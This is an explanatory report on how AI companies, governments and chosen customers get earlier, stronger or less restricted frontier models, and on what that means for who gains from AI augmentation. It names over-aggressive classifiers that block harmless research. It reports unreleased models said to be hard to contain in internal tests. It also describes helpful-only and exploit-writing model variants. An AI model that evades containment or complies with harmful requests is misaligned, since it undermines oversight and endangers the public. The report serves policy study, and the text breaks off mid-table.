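# Unequal access to the strongest AI models and who gains from AI augmentation

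## What is privileged access to AI, and why does it matter for augmentation?

Privileged access to artificial intelligence (AI) means getting a model before the public does, getting a stronger model than the public can, or using a model with fewer restrictions or higher usage limits. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their own staff use new models first. Some government agencies get access to models before release, and the companies supply chosen customers with versions they do not sell to everyone. Other people use the public product or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

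Augmentation means using AI to extend what a person or organisation can do, with humans still setting the aims and making the decisions. If it works, unequal access matters because those with access to a better model can do more than those with a worse one.

### Augmentation and autonomous AI

The idea of augmentation is older than modern AI. The American computer engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined it as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and find solutions. His list of what counts as increased capability, which the Doug Engelbart Institute reprints, ranges from faster comprehension to solving problems that had seemed insoluble.

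An autonomous AI system pursues a goal with little human involvement and makes decisions that a person would otherwise have made. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, make it harder to distinguish this autonomy from augmentation. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that agents are delegates rather than tools, because running many of them at once is more like directing a workforce than using a better instrument. A person who does this is still augmented as long as people make the decisions that matter. For example, a lawyer who has fifty agents search a case archive and then decides what to plead is augmented, while a firm whose agents choose the cases and agree the settlements has delegated most of its decisions.

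Many people who worry about autonomous AI see augmentation as safer. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, contrasts new forms of self-replicating intelligent life with "mecha suits for the human mind", according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre develops the idea as "Tool AI" in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. Aguirre says meaningful human control requires people to be closely involved in what the system does and to make the key decisions themselves. Where the system does act by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, and state how likely each guarantee is to fail and why that estimate is credible. Aguirre accepts that medicine would advance more slowly this way than with superhuman AI, in exchange for technology that people can still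 stop.

The objection is that all this depends on who gets the augmentation. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised an early version of it in a 2011 conference abstract. He wrote that people today have roughly similar intelligence. But if a person's intelligence comes to depend on how large a machine brain they can afford, and wealth in turn depends on intelligence, he argued, the two will reinforce each other and most people will end up with no part in social decisions. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio points out that even if someone found a way to control a superintelligence, society would still need institutions to stop its controllers from using it against other people.

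Supporters of augmentation mostly concede that it could give more power to people who already have plenty. Buterin acknowledged this risk in an earlier essay, according to CryptoSlate, and for that reason wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work. Aguirre calls the concentration of power a real concern even if no one ever builds superhuman AI.

The usual safety measures are themselves a source of unequal access. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers release openly, because users can strip the protections out of a downloaded model. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series on AI and economic power, argues instead that locking down the labs requires a dramatic concentration of power, and that it would be better to build defences that make wide distribution safe. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns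 that restricted releases could leave a few companies and US agencies in control.

### Five forms of privilege

The simplest form of privileged access is getting the same model as everyone else, but sooner. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview in which the federal government sees certain new models before anyone else outside the developer. Next come "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model before general release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the government's early access a "preview before the preview".

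When some users have a stronger model than the public, there may be no set date for the public to catch up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, in April 2026. Tanabe (2026) reports in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* that only selected institutions and companies could use it two months later. Trusted-access programs give vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use.

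Some insiders can also avoid safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers experiment internally with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that an employee working with such a model can use capabilities that the public version withholds. This matters mainly if safeguards also block harmless work. Cleo Nardo (2026) guessed in *Model access for third-parties*, a post on LessWrong, that safeguards would contribute little to the gap between insiders and outsiders. Several researchers disagreed in the comments, including one at the research group Forethought who reported that the filters on Anthropic's public model Fable fairly often blocked strategy research and document review.

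Differences in computing power per user are easy to overlook when people have access to the same model. AI companies let their employees train and run models on very large computing clusters, while subscribers face usage caps. Sharp and colleagues treat the number of agents as a source of advantage in its own right. More agents can try more approaches to a problem at once, and the research Sharp and colleagues cite finds larger gains on harder tasks. The returns shrink quickly when the agents are near-copies of one another, so ten times the computing power does not produce ten times the result.

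People can benefit from advance knowledge of an AI release without using the model. Shortly before OpenAI unveiled its ChatGPT browser in 2025, 13 newly opened accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The timing suggests inside information but does not prove it. OpenAI has reportedly fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Someone who knows what the next model will be able to do could also use that knowledge for larger decisions, such as what to build, whom to hire and which shares to sell.

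Nardo divides privileged access slightly differently, into non-release, deployment lag, safeguards, cost and rate limits, and elicitation, and expects non-release to do the most damage. Elicitation means getting more out of a model, for example by training it further on one's own tasks, which amounts to having a stronger model for those tasks. Nardo's list leaves out advance knowledge because the post is about using models.

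Someone can have one form of privileged access without the others. As one of Nardo's commenters pointed out, the evaluation group METR has said that OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails for a pre-release test. Permission to test a model is much more limited than permission to run a business or a research programme on it.

### Internal deployment

Inside an AI company, the same people can have all five forms. Internal deployment is the use of a model only inside the company that developed it. In an April 2025 report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues describe it as having different safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

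Internal models may have different safeguards from public ones, because a company can use a model internally at any stage of its safety preparation, including before it adds the protections for public users. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so there is some pressure to weaken them for internal use. The announcement page for Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls these "lower safeguards". The full report's broader term, different safeguards, is safer because a company worried about spies or rogue employees might also watch its staff more closely than its customers. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy has, such as reading or changing the company's code.

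Stix and colleagues define privileged access as an internal group's ability and permission to use a model before its external release. This is narrower than the opening definition, which also includes government agencies and chosen customers. But they distinguish between levels of access within a company. The whole company might have the model, including contractors, or only certain teams, or only the leadership, or in the extreme case only the chief executive. An engineer at a frontier company could therefore lack access to its best model.

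Privileged application is how those people then use the model. Light use includes getting help with a professional query. With heavier use, a worker outsources part of a project and acts on the output. In the most extensive use, the model serves as a virtual employee that makes its own decisions on whole projects and perhaps replaces teams. Light use and outsourced work are augmentation in the ordinary sense. The virtual employee approaches autonomous AI, though the company's leaders, who still set its aims, may be the most augmented people.

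Much of this was conjecture in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because companies had disclosed very little about how they used their own models.

### Relative and absolute advantage

Suppose a research hospital gets a frontier model a year before anyone else and uses it to find a cancer treatment. The hospital gains prestige and perhaps a patent, but patients who have never used the model also live longer. This is an absolute advantage because the benefit does not depend on other people lacking the model.

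Suppose two people are haggling over the price of a house, and the buyer's AI brings the price down by £10,000. The seller loses that £10,000. If the seller gets an equally good AI, the buyer's gain disappears, and both sides still have to pay for the software. A relative advantage comes from being ahead of others, so it disappears if everyone gets the same tool.

AI agents can now bargain for their users, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points to early evidence that the side with the weaker agent predictably loses. It leaves open whether this is worse than existing kinds of inequality, and notes that agents could also reduce online platforms' power over their users. Sharp and colleagues add that consumers with decent agents could compare offers, spot deceptive pricing and bargain back.

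A single capability often gives both kinds of advantage, depending on who holds it and how they use it. A model that finds flaws in software lets a defender repair a program for all its users. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes the other use. An intelligence agency with a private stock of "zero-days", flaws that have no fix yet, would want to know which of them a new model can find so that it can exploit those before they are fixed, an advantage that lasts only while others are behind.

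The distinction also affects which remedies work. When the advantage is absolute, sharing the results may be enough, and the public has little reason to mind that the hospital had the model first. But a relative advantage shrinks only when the gap between the tools narrows.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that augmentation will serve an elite is often expressed as a single thought. It is easier to test as a chain:

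1. Access to the strongest AI is unequal.
2. A better model gives its user a real edge.
3. The edge lasts or grows.
4. The edge turns into power over other people.
5. Nothing sufficient offsets it.

If all five premises hold, augmentation empowers a small group at the expense of people at large. The argument needs all five, and any one could be false while the others are true. Someone who thought each premise 80 per cent likely, and independent of the others, should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). The chance would really be higher because the premises are linked, since an advantage that grows is more likely to become power and is harder to offset.

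Commercial pressure might end unequal access. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that the industry's investments assume a global market, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Inequality also has causes other than privileged access, and opening up the restricted models would do little for average people. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes them using AI as a smarter search bar and a faster inbox, while the newest models are built for coding, research and cybersecurity work that most Americans will never see.

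A better tool does not always make a better worker, which weakens the second premise. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* cites a 2024 study in which radiologists' diagnoses became less accurate when they used an AI tool. RUSI stresses the operator's skill and the software around the model. A person with several modest agents can also sometimes outperform a person with one excellent agent.

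Ball thinks a model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors arrive. If so, the advantage from any one model would fade, but a group that is always one model ahead would still have a lasting advantage.

Relative advantage matters most in the fourth premise. A hospital with a new treatment has mainly gained the ability to do more, which is different from the ability to make others do what it wants. Money is one way to turn the first ability into the second, and Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) raises the possibility that the few parties able to afford the largest systems will capture all the economic value these systems create. In the extreme case, a party could use exclusive access to seize power directly.

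Finally, competition, law or AI itself could offset unequal access. Keep The Future Human proposes widely available assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. Sharp and colleagues suggest public agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them. Both would need to be good enough that their users no longer lose by default, but they wouldn't need to match the best private model. How good they need to be depends on the size of the gap.

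## How far ahead of the public are people inside AI companies?

People inside AI companies can usually use a new model some weeks or months before the public, and a few of their models never go on general sale. The exact lag is hard to determine because the companies seldom say when their staff started using a model. There is also no single day on which a model becomes usable, so people who agree on the facts could still give different figures for the lag.

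### From training to release

Development begins with pretraining, in which the company runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use, because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. In post-training, the company trains it to follow instructions. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

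Researchers have to try out versions of the model during training to tell whether the training is working. When a version is good enough to help with daily work, the company can give it to more of its staff. Meanwhile, testers check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and other teams develop safeguards against the dangers the testers find.

Releasing a model to the public also takes a lot of work that has little to do with how capable it is. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the company has to build classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), design an interface, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model to do things that customers want and AI researchers mostly don't,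 such as making animated videos and slides. An engineer at the company who wants help with training code can start using the model before any of this is done.

The length of the lag depends on whether one counts from the end of pretraining or from when the model was close to its finished form. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, according to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The pretrained model was not the version the public got, so OpenAI's staff had up to seven months with some form of GPT-4 but less with anything close to the finished product.

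### Helpful-only models, internal tools and computing budgets

Part of post-training normally teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Helpful-only models lack that training, so they comply with harmful requests too. Companies make them mainly for testing. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped, and a determined user may later find a way around the refusal.

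Removing a model's refusals does not make it more intelligent, so a helpful-only version is no better at summarising a contract. It might help a security researcher a lot, because the usual way to prove that a flaw is real is to write a working attack. It might also help a lot with some work in biology. Presumably few employees can use these models freely, since a stolen login would be dangerous, so the advantage belongs to certain teams more than to the whole company.

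Insiders benefit more when the safeguards on public models are cruder. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that companies had added overly aggressive classifiers to reassure regulators, and that these severely limited what customers could do, according to *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If he is right, insiders can have a noticeably better tool even when the underlying model is the same one the public uses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that it might be sensible for public models to refuse frontier machine-learning research too, so that foreign rivals cannot use them for it. Insiders would then have a less restricted model for AI development as well.

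Insiders also have tools that nobody else can buy. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Acharya and Delaney, reports that in 2025 Google was encouraging its engineers to use "Gemini for Google", an internal coding assistant it had trained on its proprietary data. (Delaney worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.) A bank or a carmaker can get some of the same benefit by connecting a public model to its own code and documents, but it usually cannot retrain a frontier model on them.

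Computing budgets are harder to compare. In *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) compared a 36-hour research run at a frontier lab with a $200-a-month subscription used to its limit. The lab's run used 31 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, while the subscriber got about 3 million in the same period. But Parekh priced the lab's run at about $1,250 at the highest list prices, which an outside company could spend on a public model. The tenfold difference therefore depends on how much users can spend at least as much as on whether they work at a lab.

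Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The letter's figures appear in a passage of Patel's essay that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes. At that share, Anthropic uses Claude about half as much as all its customers combined. The letter also estimates that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes on training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These figures come from an investor, not the company's accounts, and much of the use may come from agents running research experiments rather than employees asking questions. Still, a company with a few thousand staff would have to be giving each of them far more use of Claude than a subscriber gets.

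### Estimates of the lag

OpenAI kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for ten months, longer than it kept GPT-4 secret. Buck counts from November 2023, by which time a project called Q* existed, to the release in September 2024. This count starts with a research project rather than a finished model, so ten months is an upper limit on how long staff could have used anything like o1.

In August 2025 Acharya and Delaney wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Their main example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. OpenAI did not intend to release it for months, even as it launched GPT-5. This is good evidence that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than the ones it was selling, but weaker evidence about the general gap. A model can be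 outstanding at competition problems without being a better assistant for most other work, and the commentary gives no dates for ordinary releases.

Redwood Research's estimate is the most carefully explained, but it concerns access to information, not use of models. Buck compared having a job at a frontier AI company, with all the private knowledge it brings, to being able to see what outsiders will know a given number of months from now. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well at 2.5 months. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he had not done a proper survey and said he was not very sure.

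He reached this figure by considering three kinds of inside knowledge. He thought the most important was how companies train their models to behave safely and respond to problems, much of which never becomes public. Early knowledge of what new models can do came second, and secret algorithms came last, partly because open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. He guessed that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive, but learns about other companies no sooner than everybody else.

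Buck's estimate of 2.5 months could be too low or too high for the general public. He talks to AI company staff all the time and hears the rumours, so an ordinary member of the public is further behind than he is. He also explicitly left out the advantage of using the newest models. But a large part of his estimate comes from safety practices, which don't give anyone a better tool. He thought staff didn't learn about model capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because competition made companies release models soon after training and testing them.

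Claude Mythos was an exception, and it shows why the public's delay in learning about a model should be measured separately from its delay in using it. Buck notes that Anthropic published Mythos's evaluation results about a month after deploying it internally, but had no plans for a general release. Outsiders therefore learned what Mythos could do about a month late, and most of them had no date for when they could use it.

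Other cases from 2026 vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that when Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, the public could not use it and might have to wait weeks. Dylan Patel said in August that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February and had still not formally launched it, a lag of at least six months. The name may be a garbled version of Mythos, which would fit the dates. If so, selected customers had already been using it for months. A lag of a few weeks to about three months seems a fair guess for models that a company intends to sell to everyone, but this estimate rests on a handful of cases and the impressions of well-connected people.

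*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, described a much larger gap. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release them safely. Some people at the companies and elsewhere were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others were discussing whether to stop training new ones.

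That is a lot of sources, and some public evidence supports them. Unreleased models from both companies have produced major mathematical results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the sources are anonymous, and employees who are frightened by a model have more reason to call a reporter than those who find it a modest improvement. Mills gives no test scores or dates, so "far more powerful" could mean years ahead of anything on sale or only as good as a product due next spring. The most important news in Mills's report is that some of these models may never be released.

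Even outsiders with unusual access cannot publicly settle how far ahead people inside AI companies are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

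### What a lag is worth

How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast models are improving. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January METR (2026) found faster doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If horizons double every *D* months, someone *L* months ahead has a model whose horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. The table compares the original rate with a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days), halfway between the two newer figures.

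| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 7 months | Factor if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| 6 months | 1.81 | 3.17 |
| 10 months | 2.69 | 6.86 |

At the faster rate, a three-month lag covers about as much progress as a six-month lag did at the original pace. GPT-4's seven-month lag, which covered one doubling at the original pace, would cover nearly two.

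The longest horizon on METR's January list was 320 minutes, a little over five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the faster rate, a model three months ahead of it would manage about nine and a half hours, and one six months ahead about 17 hours, or two working days. An employee who compared the six-month-ahead model with the public one could truthfully call it far more powerful, even if the company planned to release it on an ordinary schedule. The calculation assumes that internal models follow the same trend as public ones, but earlier. A company that held back an unusual breakthrough would be further ahead than this.

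These factors are more reliable than the horizons themselves, because the value of a lag depends only on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including tasks that no human tester had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, whereas a large systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

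A single round of testing could easily miss a three-month lead between two particular models, even though some of the measurement error would affect both alike and cancel out. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the top of the range was more than four times the bottom.

A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, because the definition requires success only half the time. A model with a 17-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks of that length, and someone has to work out which ones. This hardly matters to a user who can check the answer quickly, but the model may be of little use to someone who would need two days to check it.

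The same factor in time horizon can also represent different amounts of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 1.8 today, with horizons of several hours, probably reflects more progress than the same factor did when horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

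How far insiders are ahead of the public depends most on the kind of task. METR's tasks are largely software work, and the gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An insider using a model that the public will get next quarter may therefore be well ahead in optimising code but barely ahead in deciding which research project to fund.

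METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the benefit to users directly. Researchers randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This equals the factor for a three-month lag only by coincidence, because that factor compares the lengths of the tasks that models can do alone, while the speed-up compares the hours that people need with a model's help. No general rule exists for converting one into the other, and a single optimisation task is not enough to establish one.

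### Why the gap might widen

Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow, partly because of the arithmetic above. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months leaves the public further behind, even if no company changes its release habits. Progress already seems to be speeding up at one company, at least. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. If a doubling time of 3.6 months halved, a three-month lag would mean a gap of a factor of 3.2, the same as a six-month lag before.

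Patel suspects that the number of months will grow as well, because the leading company will have more reasons to hold a model back and less to gain from releasing it. Release work takes effort away from building the next model. Patel also thinks AI could start to automate some office jobs entirely within a year or two. If each new model then threatens another group of workers, companies may fear the reaction of the public and the government, and using the model internally for research would attract less attention. Sales of the current model may also come to look trivial next to the revenue from reaching superintelligence first. Acharya and Delaney made a related point in 2025, that a company has little reason to sell competitors a tool that would speed up their research.

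The argument about release work is probably the weakest of these. Lawyers and interface designers do not train models, so hiring more of them takes little from research. Release work competes with research mainly for computing power and the time of the people who do post-training and build safeguards. Models can also do some of the release work, such as writing interface code.

Public backlash is still mostly a prediction. Dylan Patel himself says the data do not yet show AI automating office jobs from end to end, so fear of angry workers cannot explain much of today's gap. Politics may still explain some of it, since in August he blamed slow releases on regulators' worries. Secrecy is also politically risky. The Axios report made unreleased models a public issue, and a company with thousands of employees probably could not keep a much stronger model secret for long.

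AI companies can earn a great deal without selling their best models, as long as the models they do sell are good enough that customers don't leave. They still need a lot of revenue, because data centres have to be paid for and, as Dean Ball has argued, the industry's investments assume a very large market. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and has since listed its shares, but shareholders may tolerate some delay in releasing models. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced steps to slow its own development, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

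Competition is the more important test because it determines how good a company's public model has to be. Buck credits competition with shortening the lag since GPT-4, and he doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months. While several companies are close together, any company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival. This protection would fail if one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its own AI was speeding up its research. It could then release a model slightly better than its rivals' and keep its strongest models for itself. Buck also expects this to happen, so his view is closer to Patel's than his figure of 2.5 months suggests. The protection would also weaken if all the leading companies held back their best models at once for safety reasons.

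In their statements to Axios, neither company disputed that its unreleased models are much stronger. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These will widen the gap unless they slow internal use by the same amount. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that its responsibility covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, Patel is wrong to assume that companies will just follow their raw incentives. But a company willing to give up revenue for safety might also keep a dangerous model off the market.

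The gap depends on whether a company slows its internal work or only its releases. Anthropic has slowed some of its internal work. Parekh reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which gives the public a little time to catch up. It also now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one. Neither step requires Anthropic to release anything, so Patel wants to make public release a condition of using a model to build its successor.

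## How do companies choose which customers get their strongest models?

An AI company with a new model can keep it in-house, sell it to everyone, or sell it only to customers it has picked. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began picking customers for models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic and OpenAI did the same in biology. Applicants to these trusted-access programs have to show who they are and what they want the model for, and they can't get in by offering to pay more.

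### Price tiers and early testers

Most differences in access depend on price, and anyone with a credit card can move to a higher tier. On Anthropic's Pro plan the strongest models cost extra, while people on the Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on them, according to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Developers who connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface) pay by the token and are limited in how fast they can use it. This favours people with money, but the prices are public and customers don't have to give a reason for choosing the Max plan.

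Connections can help too. When its Claude 4.5 models were current, Anthropic gave start-ups in one investor's program free credits and let them skip the usual wait for higher API limits. Well-known developers and commentators, along with some business customers, often get to try a model shortly before launch. The payments company Stripe had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. Stripe reported that the model made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The trading firm IMC tested the model on its own trading analysis tests. Anthropic published both companies' reports in its launch announcement, so the early testing was also good publicity.

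Stripe's early access probably did its competitors little harm, since a tidier codebase is useful mostly regardless of what competitors have. A trading firm makes some of its money at the expense of slower traders, so a few weeks with a better model could be worth more to IMC, although running tests is far from trading on the results. These advantages start to fade on launch day, when everyone else can buy the model, but customers in the security and biology programs keep access that the public does not get.

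### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of the first group were American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).

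The partners could use Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in their own code and in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first fifty or so organisations. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

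In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

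This criterion favours big organisations by design. A flaw in Microsoft's code endangers far more people than one in a village clinic's booking system. But Microsoft also has thousands of engineers who can look for flaws without Mythos, and the clinic probably has none.

### One model, two products

From April to June, outsiders could not use Mythos Preview at all, even for ordinary programming and reasoning. Then, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. They had the same underlying model and price ($10 and $50 per million tokens) and differed only in their safeguards.

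Classifiers check what a Fable user asks for. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens if a request looks like distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Mythos 5 left out the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filter off and the cybersecurity filter on. (A US government order soon interrupted access to both products for a time.)

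Anthropic said that the filters activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable was effectively as good as Mythos. That figure is an average over all users, and some were affected far more than others. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so a virologist could have lost the better one for most of the working day, while a novelist might never have noticed the filters. Anthropic admitted that the filters also caught harmless requests. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*).

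The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still share one underlying model. Fable scores 74.6 per cent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos scores 75.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The page gives one score for both models on coding, office work and general reasoning, because the safeguards make no difference there. A lawyer or an accountant therefore loses almost nothing by not having Mythos, and access to it now matters mainly to people who work in security or the life sciences.

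Anthropic has also made Mythos easier to get. In October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and is open to applications from security professionals. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source projects can get the lowest tier, Defense Access, on any paid plan by showing a government-issued photo ID and describing their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Firms that want to use the model for simulated attacks face stricter rules, including background checks on staff. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work for a client. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier.

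Some legitimate organisations may still be refused access. Anthropic's October guidance, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists several grounds for refusal, such as a risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

### OpenAI's and Google's programs

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also offered $10 million in API credits, according to Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026). The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, and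 Daybreak Red is for organisations that need to simulate attacks or write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. These included defence and law enforcement organisations, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), so OpenAI seems less wary of such customers than Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much customers gain from approval. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, and Daybreak Blue raised this only to 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Daybreak Red customers, completed 95.0 per cent.

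OpenAI chose requests that its ordinary models refuse, so the test measures permission more than ability. On tests of ability, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the standard model at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up, perhaps because its reports were shorter. It also did worse on a harder exploit test with a limited number of steps. A security team that moved from Blue to Red would get an assistant that is much more compliant but less able at some tasks.

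Daybreak Blue also gives its members less of an advantage on the newest models. In August it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for them. By late November, according to OpenAI's guide to the program, members got fewer refusals than the public on that model and some later ones, but the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
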